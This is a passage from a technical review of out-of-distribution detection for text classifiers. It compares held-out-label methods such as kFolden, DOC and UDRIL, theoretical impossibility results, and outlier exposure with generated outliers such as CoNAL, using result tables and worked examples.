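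Tan and colleagues measure the equal error rate, the error at the threshold where the share of OOD texts accepted equals the share of ID texts rejected. Ni'mah, Fang and colleagues (2021), in *ProtoInfoMax*, later ran the method again and got a much smaller improvement on Amazon reviews:

| Study and test | Prototypes alone | With simulated unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues, Amazon reviews | 46.5 | 24.0 |
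| Tan and colleagues, requests to dialogue systems | 26.9 | 24.1 |
| Ni'mah and colleagues, Amazon reviews | 38.7 | 37.5 |
| Ni'mah and colleagues, dialogue requests, one known label | 42.0 | 39.0 |
| Ni'mah and colleagues, dialogue requests, two known labels | 52.5 | 48.2 |

The original gain on Amazon reviews slightly worsened classification, with errors on ID reviews rising from 7.3% to 9.1%. The gain depended on the simulated unknowns. When Tan and colleagues removed the penalty on them but kept the other penalty, the equal error rate returned to 47.8%. The test also closely matched the training, because the OOD reviews in both came from other product categories. In the dialogue test, where people had labelled the OOD requests by hand, the gain was only 2.8 points. That difference may explain the smaller gain, but Tan and colleagues suggest it was smaller because some of their dialogue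 tasks came from similar businesses.

Ni'mah and colleagues suggest several reasons their replication was weaker, including different software and shorter training (60 epochs, compared with 5,000 in the original). Their own method, which trains a similarity score to separate ID from OOD texts directly, reached 24.5% on Amazon reviews, about the same as the original figure.

The simulated unknowns in both studies come from other tasks, so neither study directly tests holding out labels within one text task. The closest evidence for that is still PEELER's results on images.

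### One yes-or-no output per label

DOC, the text classifier with a separate yes-or-no output for each label, uses known labels as negative examples in another way. Shu and colleagues train output i to be high on texts with label i and low on all others, so each text is a negative example for k − 1 outputs. If a developer deleted the sports output after training, the remaining outputs would all tend to be low on match reports, which is the right response to an unknown topic. One training run therefore achieves something similar to holding out each label in turn. As in kFolden, though, the network has trained on match reports but would not have trained on a truly unknown topic.

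DOC also sets its thresholds without any OOD text. For each label, it takes the outputs p on that label's training texts and treats them as the lower half of a bell curve centred on 1. The standard deviation is then the square root of the average of (1 − p)², and the threshold is

t_i = max(0.5, 1 − 3σ_i)

If four training texts have outputs of 0.99, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.90, σ is about 0.058 and the threshold is about 0.83. A label whose training texts have less consistent outputs gets a lower threshold, but never below 0.5.

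Shu and colleagues tested DOC on posts from 20 newsgroups after training it on only some of the groups. They report macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each label and averages the results, with rejection counted as one more label. They average the scores over ten random choices of training groups.

| Known groups | OpenMax | DOC, all thresholds 0.5 | DOC, fitted thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
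| 5 of 20 | 35.7 | 75.9 | 82.3 |
| 10 of 20 | 59.9 | 84.0 | 85.2 |
| 15 of 20 | 76.2 | 87.4 | 86.2 |

OpenMax, an image method by Bendale and Boult, adds an "unknown" output to a softmax classifier. Fitted thresholds help most when most of the test posts are from unknown groups. With 15 known groups, they reject too many posts from known groups and do slightly worse than a threshold of 0.5. On Amazon reviews sorted into 50 product types, with a quarter of the types known, the same three methods scored 41.6, 51.1 and 61.2.

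The comparison doesn't include an ordinary softmax classifier with a confidence threshold, so DOC's lead over OpenMax doesn't show how much the yes-or-no outputs contribute.

### Removing the right answer from the options

If a language model's prompt lists the possible labels, developers can hold out a label by leaving it off the list. Zaera, Popa and colleagues (2025) use this method in *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* to train UDRIL, a system that identifies the intent behind a user's message.

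UDRIL has three stages. A small DistilBERT classifier ranks the known intents for a message. A clustering method then measures how well the message fits the training data. If the fit is good, the system keeps the classifier's answer. Otherwise, it sends the message and descriptions of the classifier's top three intents to Llama 3.1-8B, an open language model, which picks one of the three or answers "out of scope".

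Each training message appears twice in the language model's fine-tuning data:

1. With the classifier's top three intents as options and the true intent as the answer.
2. With three random intents as options, none of them the true one, and "out of scope" as the answer.

A request to change a booking might first appear with "change booking", "cancel booking" and "confirm booking" as its options, and then with "opening hours", "parking" and "gift cards". Because the right answer depends on the options, the model can't learn it from the message alone and has to compare the message with the options. This may be why an explicit "out of scope" answer works here, while the extra label did so badly for Vyas and colleagues. In their ensemble, the extra label always stood for the same 20 classes, so each network could learn to recognise those classes.

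The second kind of example is rather easy because its options are random. The options for a real out-of-scope message are the three intents that the classifier ranks highest, and some may look plausible. Taking the classifier's top four intents and removing the true one would match real use more closely.

The fine-tuning set is small, with five messages per intent. For the company's own dataset, which has 42 intents, that makes 210 messages and 420 examples. The test data consists of real messages to a deployed system. When every message went to the language model, fine-tuning changed the results as follows:

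| Company data, all messages sent to Llama | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of out-of-scope messages | 0.403 | 0.698 |
| Precision of "out of scope" answers | 0.514 | 0.508 |
| Accuracy on in-scope messages | 0.768 | 0.856 |

Fine-tuning increased the number of false alarms, even though precision barely changed. For every 100 out-of-scope messages, the model correctly flagged 40 before fine-tuning and 70 afterwards. Given its precision, it also wrongly flagged about 38 in-scope messages before and 68 afterwards. In-scope accuracy still rose, so fine-tuning must have corrected more in-scope errors than it added.

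The trade-off was less favourable on the three public datasets, which come from live chatbots. In-scope accuracy hardly changed on Curekart (0.817 to 0.815), but fell from 0.806 to 0.743 on SOFMattress and from 0.599 to 0.547 on Powerplay11. The overall F1 score still rose on all three. Zaera and colleagues think in-scope accuracy is more likely to fall where the first classifier is weak, as on Powerplay11.

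In normal use, the language model receives only the messages that the small classifier is uncertain about. The classifier can't reject messages itself, so any out-of-scope message it handles alone is an error. On Curekart, between 70% and 96% of out-of-scope messages reached the language model, depending on the threshold, and out-of-scope recall can't exceed that share.

None of these tests isolates the effect of training on examples that leave out the true intent. Zaera and colleagues compare the original Llama with one fine-tuned on examples with and without the true intent, but not with one fine-tuned only on examples that include it. Some of the gain could therefore come from learning the task format or the meaning of the intents.

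Indirect evidence that such examples matter comes from a related task, in which a language model must choose a software function to carry out a request. Lin, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Hammer*, found that as fine-tuning made a model better at calling functions, it became worse at recognising when none was suitable. They added 7,500 examples with no suitable function to a training set of 60,000, or about 11% of the total. Excluded-answer examples make up half of UDRIL's fine-tuning data. If the same trade-off applies to intents, ordinary fine-tuning alone would be unlikely to raise recall of out-of-scope messages so much, and a smaller share of excluded-answer examples might reduce the in-scope losses.

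### Held-out labels for choosing a detector's settings

Many detectors have settings that their developers choose by testing on real OOD data, which may not resemble what the detector later receives. Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, use held-out classes for this step instead. The classifier in the final system is an ordinary one, trained on every class. The procedure is as follows:

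1. Choose a number M, and pick M of the n training classes at random.
2. Train a copy of the classifier on the other n − M classes only.
3. Repeat this with new random choices to get N copies.
4. For each copy, draw S test sets that mix known images with images from its missing classes.
5. Search for the detector settings φ that give the highest average AUROC over all copies and test sets.
6. Repeat for other values of M, and draw fresh test sets to compare the best settings for each.
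7. Apply the winning settings to the original classifier and discard the copies.

The quantity to maximise in step 5 is

A(φ, M) = (1/N) · Σ_i (1/S) · Σ_j AUROC(φ; copy i, test set j)

Unlike kFolden's sub-models, the copies never train on images from their missing classes, so the simulation is closer to what happens when a real unknown class appears.

M must be large enough for the held-out classes to cover many kinds of unknown input, but small enough that the copies stay similar to the full classifier. For CIFAR-10, Mondal and colleagues tried every M from 1 to 5 with ten random choices of classes each, which makes 50 copies. Training 50 copies of a BERT-base text classifier would take 12.5 hours at 15 minutes per copy, but the final system would need only one classifier.

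The rule for choosing M compares AUROCs from different simulated problems, so it can favour an M just because its missing classes are easy to detect. On ImageNet-200, for three of the five detectors in the study, the chosen M had the lowest or joint lowest average AUROC on the real test sets among the four values tried. In each case, that AUROC was less than one point below the best.

The study compares held-out classes with two other ways to tune without OOD data. One uses images of random noise, and the other training images with small changes designed to mislead the classifier. Held-out classes helped most with the two detectors that have several settings, VRA with three and PLF with seven. Both reshape the classifier's internal features before computing a score. On the two CIFAR datasets, tuning with held-out classes gave each detector its best AUROC in 10 of 12 tests.

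These counts don't measure the size of the gains. With CIFAR-100 as the training data, PLF's AUROC averaged 67.6% after tuning on noise, 80.1% with misleading images and 80.9% with held-out classes. For a nearest-neighbour detector on CIFAR-10, tuning on held-out classes gave the best result on all six tests, but by less than 0.1 points each. Mondal and colleagues write that their method gave PLF the best result on all five ImageNet-1K tests with ResNet-50, but their table shows this for only three.

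Tuning on real OOD images was sometimes better and sometimes worse than tuning on held-out classes. Across the five detectors on the two ImageNet datasets, tuning on held-out classes gave a higher near-OOD AUROC in eight of ten comparisons, usually by less than a point, and a lower far-OOD AUROC in all ten, by up to 3.4 points. This is probably because held-out classes from the same dataset resemble near-OOD images more than far-OOD ones. The real OOD images also came from the same collection as one of the far-OOD test sets, which may have given tuning on them an advantage.

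These results are all on images, but text detectors have similar settings to choose, such as kFolden's temperature or the layer that supplies the features for a distance score. An older system suggests that the approach can work for language too. In *Out-of-Domain Utterance Detection Using Classification Confidences of Multiple Topics*, Lane, Kawahara and colleagues (2007) built a detector for a spoken-phrase translator. One classifier per topic gives a confidence C_j, and the detector accepts a phrase if the weighted sum Σ w_j · C_j reaches a threshold.

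To choose the weights, Lane and colleagues treat each topic in turn as out-of-domain. They remove its confidence from the sum, fit the other weights to separate its phrases from the rest, and average the weights over all rounds. This reduced detection errors by up to 8.1 percentage points, a 40% relative reduction, compared with using the highest topic confidence alone. The resulting detector performed about as well as an equivalent one trained on real out-of-domain phrases.

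## What held-out labels can teach about unknown text

On AG News, the kFolden sub-model with sports held out can learn to make low-confidence predictions on sports stories only by telling them apart from the rest. Learning to recognize this one class doesn't guarantee that its predictions will also be low-confidence on other unknown text.

Li and colleagues rely on intuition for that further step. They expect the ensemble's output on an OOD text to approach the uniform distribution, because every sub-model has been trained on texts whose label is not among its outputs. But the loss includes only texts with the k known labels, so it doesn't constrain the output for an OOD text such as a recipe. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, point out that a classifier has to extrapolate on such inputs. If a text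 has zero probability under the training distribution, the true probability of a label given that text is undefined, so there is no correct value for training to approach.

### Two models with the same loss

A small example shows how much the loss leaves open. Suppose four numbers between 0 and 1 summarise a text: w, s, b and t, its evidence for world affairs, sports, business, and science and technology. Every training story has a 1 for its own topic and 0 for the others. Here are two rules for the logits of a sub-model:

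- Rule 1: each visible label's logit is six times its evidence, so science gets 6t.
- Rule 2: the same, except that science gets 6(1 − w − s − b).

On every training story, 1 − w − s − b equals t, so the two rules give identical outputs and losses on both held-out and visible texts. They differ on a recipe with no evidence for any topic. Rule 1 makes all the logits zero and the probabilities equal. Rule 2 uses "science" to mean "none of the others", so it gives science a logit of 6 and a probability of 99.5%.

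These are the ensemble's scores when all four sub-models follow the same rule. (The one with science held out has no science logit, so it behaves the same way under both.)

| Incoming text | Evidence | Score, Rule 1 | Score, Rule 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News science story | t = 1 | 75% | 75% |
| Sports story from an unfamiliar outlet | s = 1 | 75% | 75% |
| Health story | t = 0.6 | 71% | 75% |
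| Recipe | None | 25% | 75% |

Whether the recipe works depends on which rule training produces. In this example it would probably be Rule 1, which treats the labels alike and needs smaller weights, but real labels are less alike. If technology stories share little vocabulary, the absence of sporting, financial and diplomatic words may be an easier cue than the presence of technical ones, and a network could learn something closer to Rule 2.

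The health story scores high under both rules. A report on a drug trial shares words such as "researchers" with science stories, and only the sub-model with science held out has learned to give low confidence to texts with such words. That sub-model doesn't affect the science score, and the other three have learned that the same words are good evidence for science. In general, when an unknown text closely resembles texts with one known label, every sub-model that can predict that label has been trained to predict it confidently.

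Both rules also accept the sports story and label it correctly, which is right if the aim is to find new topics. A developer who wanted to flag unfamiliar outlets would get little help, because no part of the objective rewards telling one outlet from another. kFolden's near-chance result on AGNews-EXT, where only the source of the articles changes, is therefore expected.

### The case for transfer

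The best argument for held-out labels is that they are difficult stand-ins for unknown text. Sports stories share a format, a period and much of their vocabulary with the other AG News topics. To give held-out sports stories low confidence, a sub-model needs a fairly tight boundary around the visible topics, and that boundary may also exclude much more distant texts, such as recipes. Carelessly chosen outside text could be so easy to tell apart from the visible topics that the sub-model wouldn't learn a tight boundary. *Large-Scale Open-Set Classification Protocols for ImageNet* (2022) cites earlier evidence that negative examples too far from the known classes don't help.

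Experimental support comes from work on images. In *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018) trained networks to classify MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 objects, and to give high-entropy outputs on examples from some other classes. This made the networks significantly better at handling inputs from different datasets, including Devanagari characters and photographs of house numbers.

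This argument can fail because a boundary that excludes sports may still be open on other sides. In a network whose last layer is linear, confidence can even grow as a text's features move further from those of the training texts. Ignoring constant terms, doubling the length of a feature vector doubles the logits. If they go from (2, 0, 0) to (4, 0, 0), the top probability rises from 79% to 96%. A text whose features lie further out in the same direction as those of business stories would get a more confident business label, unless the earlier layers happened to prevent this.

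*Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to a direct test. It divides ImageNet classes into known, negative and unknown classes, with the unknown classes appearing only at test time. One of its training methods aims for even probabilities on the negative classes, as kFolden does on held-out labels, although it uses the divergence in the opposite direction. This training improved almost all the detection scores applied afterwards. But most methods worked well on new images from the negative classes and tended to do poorly on images from the unknown classes, especially in the harder conditions.

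Those conditions varied how similar the classes were. Detection was easiest when the known classes were 116 kinds of dog and the unknown ones were 166 non-animal classes. It was harder when the known, negative and unknown classes came from the same branches of the category tree. The results suggest that some uncertainty transfers to new classes, but that success on a held-out class overstates success on a new one.

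### What would settle it for text

A text experiment could measure the same gap in kFolden by comparing each sub-model's confidence on new texts with its held-out label to its confidence on texts whose label never appeared in training. The most useful control would be the same ensemble with γ = 0, which removes the penalty but keeps the missing outputs, the padding and the averaging. If the penalty lowered confidence on held-out labels but not on absent ones, the sub-models would have learned to recognise only particular classes.

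The number of known labels should matter, because each label, when held out, gives one example of an unfamiliar topic. AGNews-FM has 116,000 training texts but only four labels, so it gives only four such examples. Another 100,000 sports stories would teach the ensemble more about sports but wouldn't add a fifth. More labels don't fully solve the problem for kFolden, since each sub-model is still trained with only one held-out label. Holding out groups of labels gives each classifier more variety, and an entropy margin might reduce overfitting to the held-out labels.

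The number of labels and their variety should be tested separately. An experiment could use equal amounts of training text to compare eight kinds of banking request with a more varied set, such as one kind of request from each of eight fields. It could then sort the absent labels by their similarity to the nearest known label and report AUROC at each level of similarity. The 2026 tuning procedure could be adapted for this because it already trains classifiers without some of their classes.

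### Is the classifier answering the right question?

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) object to the whole practice of detecting OOD inputs with a classifier trained on known classes. Confidence scores measure whether the model is unsure which known label to choose, and distance scores measure whether the features are far from those seen in training. Neither score measures whether the input came from another distribution, so either can be wrong about that.

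In one experiment, a network learned to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy. Its features for dogs, which it had not seen in training, overlapped almost completely with its features for cats, because nothing in the task required it to tell the two apart. Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance.

A classifier can fail this way even when the unfamiliar input doesn't resemble its training data. A smaller network trained on cars and trucks labelled dogs as trucks with high confidence, nearly the same as its confidence on real trucks. The features that separated trucks from cars evidently also responded to dogs.

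Changing the score can't recover a distinction missing from the features. To estimate this limit, Li, Lu and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both ID and OOD images, which a real detector could not do. Even this "oracle" made errors on difficult datasets, although the limit is approximate because a nonlinear classifier might separate features that a linear one can't. They also found that detectors often leave useful information unused. Keeping only the feature directions that best separated a given OOD dataset raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than ten points on average, but directions chosen for one dataset could hurt detection on another.

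Confidence is also a poor way to tell ambiguous ID inputs from OOD inputs. ImageNet photographs that show several labelled objects are ID but produce high uncertainty, much like the story about a football club's finances. Li, Lu and colleagues found that confidence scores separated these photographs from OOD images with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

Nearly all the evidence is from images. The one language test trained BART, a pretrained language model, to judge how two sentences relate. At the threshold that accepted 95% of in-distribution pairs, four confidence scores also accepted 95.0% to 95.7% of pairs from SNLI, a dataset based on image captions, and 82.6% to 88.4% of pairs from QNLI, which is based on questions about Wikipedia. The paper's main text gives a figure above 92% for QNLI, but its table contradicts this. SNLI uses the same three labels as the training data, so accepting its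 pairs may be right. The QNLI result is more worrying because QNLI poses a different task.

### Which objections apply to held-out labels

The dog experiment applies to kFolden almost unchanged. With airplanes, cats and trucks as labels, each sub-model would learn to classify two of the classes and give uncertain predictions for the third, so it would need the same distinctions as an ordinary three-way classifier. Training would still not reward separating cats from dogs. If dogs had the same features as cats, the two sub-models with a cat output would be equally confident about both animals, and cats and dogs would each score about 67%.

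Holding out a class could help more with dogs that look like trucks. A network trained to separate cars from trucks while giving low-confidence predictions for cats may also give low-confidence predictions for dogs. But kFolden rotates the held-out label, so its other two sub-models train with "cat" as a label and might confidently classify the dog as a cat. Permanently removing the "cat" label would avoid that error, but the classifier could then never identify cats.

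Li, Lu and colleagues also examine three common remedies.

**Ensembles.** They argue that disagreement between plausible models reflects a shortage of ID data, so it should vanish as data accumulates, even though OOD inputs still exist. They tested this with a Bayesian treatment of one linear layer, which averages over the weights that fit the data. As training data increased, detection worsened until it was close to a single model's. This result is weaker evidence about separately trained deep networks, which can agree on all ID data and still differ elsewhere, as Rules 1 and 2 do. kFolden's sub-models also have different training targets, so they can't all become the same model. However, that built-in disagreement concerns known labels, and three of the four sub-models can still label a health story as science.

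Outlier exposure closely resembles holding out labels, because it also trains the classifier to give even probabilities on selected inputs. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and a large set of other photographs as outliers, it improved detection on most datasets with new classes, but not on MNIST digits, which look very different from the outliers. Similarly, holding out news topics should not improve detection of recipes. Outlier exposure also reduced accuracy on known classes under non-semantic shift by more than 10%. It is unclear whether holding out labels does the same. The penalised texts belong to known labels, and the other sub-models still learn to classify them, but the kFolden paper reports accuracy only on ID texts, not on texts like the unfamiliar outlet's sports stories.

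Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, plus an added "unseen" class with cups and skyscrapers as examples. The network rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but failed to reject hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. kFolden has no "unseen" class, so it avoids forcing unrelated classes under one label, but it still depends on examples that resemble the eventual unknowns.

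Pretraining weakens the objections but doesn't remove them. Across 54 image models, those pretrained on data that included classes similar to the OOD images detected those images much better. Text classifiers usually start from a model pretrained on a wide range of text, so features that separate recipes from technology stories probably exist before fine-tuning begins. Fine-tuning may therefore not need to create these features, but it may still do nothing to preserve them or make the classifier use them.

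The "wrong question" criticism also means that the usual scores aren't guaranteed to work. An answer to one question can still be useful evidence about another, and Li, Lu and colleagues acknowledge that these scores sometimes do reasonably well. But their experiments show that performance varies with the unknown class, which the developer doesn't know in advance.

### What no detector can promise

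Several theoretical results limit what any detector can do, including those that use held-out labels. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath prove that every score does no better than guessing on at least one other distribution, even if the detector is given the exact ID distribution. They assume, roughly, that different inputs can share a score.

The proof moves probability between inputs with equal scores. Suppose four news stories are equally likely, and a detector scores two of them 0.9 and the other two 0.6. A second source publishes only one story from each pair, both equally often. Its scores have the same distribution as the first source's, so AUROC is 50%. Few people would want a detector to reject those stories. Useful detection is therefore still possible, but only after someone specifies which kinds of unknown text matter.

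A second proposition is that no detector can be right every time if the ID and OOD sources overlap, meaning that both can produce the same text. An article about a medical device might appear under "science and technology" in one newspaper and under "health" in another, and nobody could tell from the text alone which label its editor chose.

The same paper explains how a very accurate generative model can fail at detection. Suppose a million ID items are equally likely, and a model wrongly assigns 1% of its probability to 10,000 foreign items, spread evenly. Each foreign item then has a probability of one in a million, while each ID item has 0.99 in a million. The model generates ID items 99% of the time, yet it assigns every foreign item a higher probability than any ID item.

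Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, ask whether one algorithm can approach the best possible error as ID training data grows, at a guaranteed rate for every pair of ID and OOD distributions in some collection. If the collection includes every possible pair, the answer is no, because some pairs overlap. It can still be no when overlap is ruled out, under three conditions:

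- For every input, at least one of the available classifiers would reject it.
- The classifiers have limited flexibility, in the sense that they can't split arbitrarily large sets of inputs into accepted and rejected in every possible way. Neural networks of a fixed size generally meet this condition.
- There is no upper limit on how many inputs a classifier can accept.

Holding out labels does not avoid the impossibility results, because Fang and colleagues count as an algorithm any procedure that turns a labelled ID training set into a classifier, including training k sub-models and averaging them. Treating sports as unknown rearranges the information in the training set but adds none about health stories. It can help only if future unknowns are suitably related to the known labels, which is an assumption about the world. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang,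 Li and Liu (2024) extend the theory to the usual evaluation measures and again find both impossibility theorems and practical cases where the theorems' conditions may not hold.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) strengthens the negative result. Without overlap, detection can remain impossible even if any classifier is allowed and the amount of training data can depend on the distribution. Any finite sample is consistent with infinitely many ID distributions. An input missing from the sample may be ID under one of them and OOD under another, so either accepting or rejecting it could be an error.

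The positive results all add assumptions. Fang and colleagues show that detection is learnable without overlap if the set of possible inputs is finite and the network is large enough. Texts of limited length form a finite set, but with a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens and a limit of 512 tokens per text, there are more than 10^2,292 possible texts, and no training set covers a meaningful share of them. If only a finite number of ID distributions are considered and inputs are bounded, detection is learnable exactly when one classifier can do almost as well as possible on the ID data and on every OOD distribution that might accompany it.

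A gap between ID and OOD inputs is a more practical assumption. If every OOD text is more than a known distance τ from every possible ID text, a detector can safely accept anything within τ of a training text. As the training set grows, these neighbourhoods cover more of the ID distribution. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that this works, and that a fixed amount of data is enough if the ID inputs also lie within a region of known size. They obtain similar results without a gap when the supports are disjoint and either distribution has a sufficiently smooth density. They suggest that conditions like these may explain why detectors often work in practice.

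A nearest-neighbour score requires features that leave a gap between known and unknown text. Such a gap is plausible between news and recipes but doubtful between science and health, since some articles could carry either label. Fang and colleagues leave open whether near-OOD detection is feasible in general.

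## Detectors trained on outside or generated text

Holding out sports stories can teach a classifier about sports, but not about health or recipes. A developer can cover such topics by also training the classifier on texts that fit none of its labels, either taken from another corpus or written by a language model. This usually requires only one classifier, so a new text goes through one model instead of k.

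### Outlier exposure

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich introduced this kind of training in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018). The classifier trains on its labelled texts and on outside texts x′ at the same time, with the loss

L = (mean cross-entropy on ID texts) + λ · (mean over outside texts of −(1/k) · Σ_j log f_j(x′))

Here f_j(x′) is the probability of label j, and λ sets the weight of the outside texts. With four news labels, the second mean is lowest when every label gets 25%, which makes it log 4, or 1.39. If a recipe gets 97% for science and technology and 1% for each other label, its term in that mean is 3.46.

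As in kFolden, the training target for outliers is even probabilities, but the outliers are different. Well-chosen outside texts have none of the known labels, so one classifier can learn to give even probabilities for all of them. kFolden needs several sub-models because its outliers have labels that the finished system must still recognise.

kFolden's penalty cannot exceed log(k − 1), but this one has no upper limit, because −log f_j keeps growing as the probability of any label approaches zero. An unbounded penalty corrects overconfidence quickly, but it does more damage if a supposed outlier really belongs to a known class.

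The original text experiments used gated recurrent units, an older type of network that reads text word by word, and outliers from WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles. With film-review sentences as ID text, the average AUROC after outlier exposure was 89% in one of the paper's tables and 90% in another.

Xu and colleagues later tried the method on BERT with Wikitext-103, a larger Wikipedia collection. On the four datasets from their kFolden comparison, mean AUROC rose from 71.1% to 74.6%, and accuracy on the known labels hardly changed.

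### Choosing the outside corpus

If an outside corpus is too easy to tell apart from the training data, the classifier may learn little from it about unfamiliar topics. Encyclopedia paragraphs, for example, differ from TREC-10 questions in length, punctuation and tone. Such a corpus may still help. Outlier exposure with Wikitext raised AUROC on TREC-10 from 76.6% to 85.0%, although the 76.6% figure has a standard error of 4.4 points. It added 1.9 points on AGNews and made no difference on TACRED.

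A corpus closer to the task, by contrast, can contain texts that fit the known labels. Hofmann and colleagues give C4, a large collection of web pages, as a typical source of outliers for text. Any such collection contains match reports and company news, and outlier exposure would train the four-topic news classifier to be unsure about them. Removing them first requires a way to tell which web pages fit a known label, which is close to the problem the detector is supposed to solve.

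One alternative is to search for outliers in the unlabelled texts a system already holds. *Both Topology and Text Matter* (2026) does this for graphs in which every node has a text, such as papers linked by citations. A language model reads a few texts from a cluster of unlabelled nodes and assigns each to a category, adding new categories as it goes. Only texts in the leading categories become outliers, so one odd judgement has little effect. This approach needs unlabelled data that contains unknown topics, which a new system may not have.

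Some tasks have no large outside corpus. Hofmann and colleagues give the example of translation from a language with few speakers. Their detector, AP-OOD, can learn from however many outliers are available, because it treats exp(−d²) as the probability that a text is ID, where d² is the text's squared distance from the training data. An ID text adds d² to the loss, and an outlier adds −λ · log(1 − exp(−d²)). With λ = 1, an outlier at a squared distance of 0.1 has a 90% probability of being ID under this formula and adds 2.35 to the loss. At a squared distance of 3, the probability is 5% and the outlier adds 0.05, so nearby outliers affect training much more than distant ones.

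### Asking a language model for unknown texts

Xu and colleagues want outliers that look like the training texts but belong to new classes. Wikipedia fails the first requirement, and small edits to known texts usually fail the second. Their method, CoNAL, has a language model write the outliers:

1. Give GPT-3 an instruction, such as a request for a varied list of news genres, followed by the known labels. The model continues the list with new ones. Repeat this five times and pool the results.
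2. Remove synonyms of the known labels with an online thesaurus. If "joy" is a known emotion, "happiness" goes.
3. Pick a new label at random. Show GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, one labelled example from each known class, and ask for a text with the new label. Repeat until there are 100,000 texts.
4. Train the classifier on the labelled and generated texts together, with a loss that compares its confidence on the two.

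The thesaurus removed about a fifth of the proposed labels for Emotion and TREC-10, but only 2% for AGNews and TACRED, where overlapping labels are rarely synonyms.

In their tests, Xu and colleagues also deleted the hidden class's name from GPT-3's list, in case GPT-3 had seen the dataset. Related labels remained. The list still included "despair" when "sadness" was hidden, and "technology" when science and technology was hidden. A developer would welcome such guesses in practice, but they suggest that the method works best when a well-read person would think of the missing classes, as with news sections and common emotions.

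The loss in step 4 is

L = (mean cross-entropy on ID texts) + λ · (mean over pairs of max(0, c(x_gen) − c(x_ID)))

where c is the MSP, each pair has one generated and one ID text, and λ is 1. Suppose two ID texts have confidences of 0.90 and 0.60, and two generated texts have 0.80 and 0.50. Of the four pairs, only 0.80 against 0.60 is in the wrong order. Its difference is 0.20, so the mean is 0.20/4 = 0.05.

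AUROC counts these same pairs, and three of the four are in the right order here, so the AUROC is 75%. The penalty reaches zero once the classifier is at least as confident on every ID text as on every generated text. Outlier exposure would keep lowering the classifier's confidence on both generated texts until every label had the same probability. Like the entropy margin of Vyas and colleagues, the contrastive loss requires only a difference in confidence between known and unknown inputs, but it compares individual texts instead of averages.

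### How much the source of the examples matters

Xu and colleagues varied the source of the outliers while keeping the classifier the same. These are mean AUROCs over the four datasets:

| Source of outliers | Contrastive loss | Outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain classifier) | 71.1 | 71.1 |
| Wikitext | 74.1 | 74.6 |
| Generated from an instruction alone | 74.6 | not tested |
| Generated from an instruction and known examples | 77.9 | not tested |
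| Generated from proposed new labels (CoNAL) | 79.4 | 76.0 |
| Generated from the true missing label | 80.6 | not tested |
| Real texts from the missing class | 88.0 | 96.7 |

Replacing Wikitext with CoNAL's texts while keeping the contrastive loss adds 5.3 points, so part of the gain comes from the texts. CoNAL also scores 5.5 points higher than kFolden, the best earlier method in the study.

Generating texts that match the label would improve detection more than guessing the missing label better. Giving the generator the right label raises AUROC by only 1.2 points, while replacing its texts with real ones adds another 7.4. When Xu and colleagues read the output for AGNews, 82% of the proposed labels were new, but only 41% of the texts belonged to a new class. For example, GPT-J was prompted for a story about relationships but generated one about the swimmer Michael Phelps moving house while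 he finished his Olympic career, and sports was already a known label.

In the last row, which uses real outliers, outlier exposure is 8.7 points better than the contrastive loss because it can safely push every outlier to minimum confidence. About three-quarters of that difference comes from TACRED, where the contrastive loss reaches only 63.1% even with real examples, compared with 89.0% for outlier exposure. With CoNAL's generated texts, AUROC on TACRED is 50.9%, no better than guessing.

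Proposing the labels cost a few cents, and generating 100,000 texts took several hours on a graphics card with 48 GB of memory. For TACRED, a format check rejected about 90% of the output, so getting the same number of usable texts took roughly ten times as many attempts. Classifier training took 30 minutes instead of 15, regardless of the number of labels. As few as 1,000 generated texts improved AUAC on all four datasets.

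Using a larger classifier can help about as much as training on outliers. CoNAL raised BERT-base's mean AUAC by 3.0 points. Replacing BERT-base with an ordinarily trained RoBERTa-large raised it by 2.8 points, but the larger model is slower to run. CoNAL also improved the larger classifiers, but by less.

### When generated outliers belong to known classes

Outlier exposure on CoNAL's texts cut accuracy on TREC-10 from 96.6% to 71.3% and AUROC from the plain classifier's 76.6% to 74.2%. With the contrastive loss and the same texts, accuracy was 96.4% and AUROC 90.8%.

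Xu and colleagues attribute the damage to generated texts that resemble ID texts. Of the texts generated for AGNews, 50.5% belonged to a known class. For TREC-10 they checked the generated labels instead, and 52.2% overlapped with known ones. TREC-10's classes are very broad. One of them, "entity", covers all objects and events, so it includes most new labels a language model might propose.

They tested the explanation by building outlier sets that mixed real TREC-10 questions from the missing class with ones from known classes. As the share of known-class questions rose, accuracy fell with outlier exposure but stayed level with the contrastive loss.

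However, contamination alone doesn't explain a fall of 25 points. Suppose the classifier sees equal numbers of ID and generated questions, and half the generated ones are indistinguishable from ID questions. For every two ID questions, there is then one indistinguishable generated question, with a target of 25% on each of the four labels. The best prediction averages these targets, which gives the correct label (2 × 100% + 25%)/3, or 75%, so the classifier is less confident but still ranks the correct label first.

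On AGNews, outlier exposure only reduced accuracy from 96.1% to 95.6%, even though the generated texts were about as contaminated as TREC-10's labels. The main difference is the amount of labelled text. TREC-10 has about 2,800 training questions, compared with 100,000 generated ones. Training for 5,000 steps with 40 texts of each kind per step would use each training question about 71 times and each generated question twice. The classifier could memorise the labels of the training questions while learning from the much more varied generated ones to give questions of this sort even probabilities. A new question would then get nearly even probabilities, and small accidental differences would decide its label.

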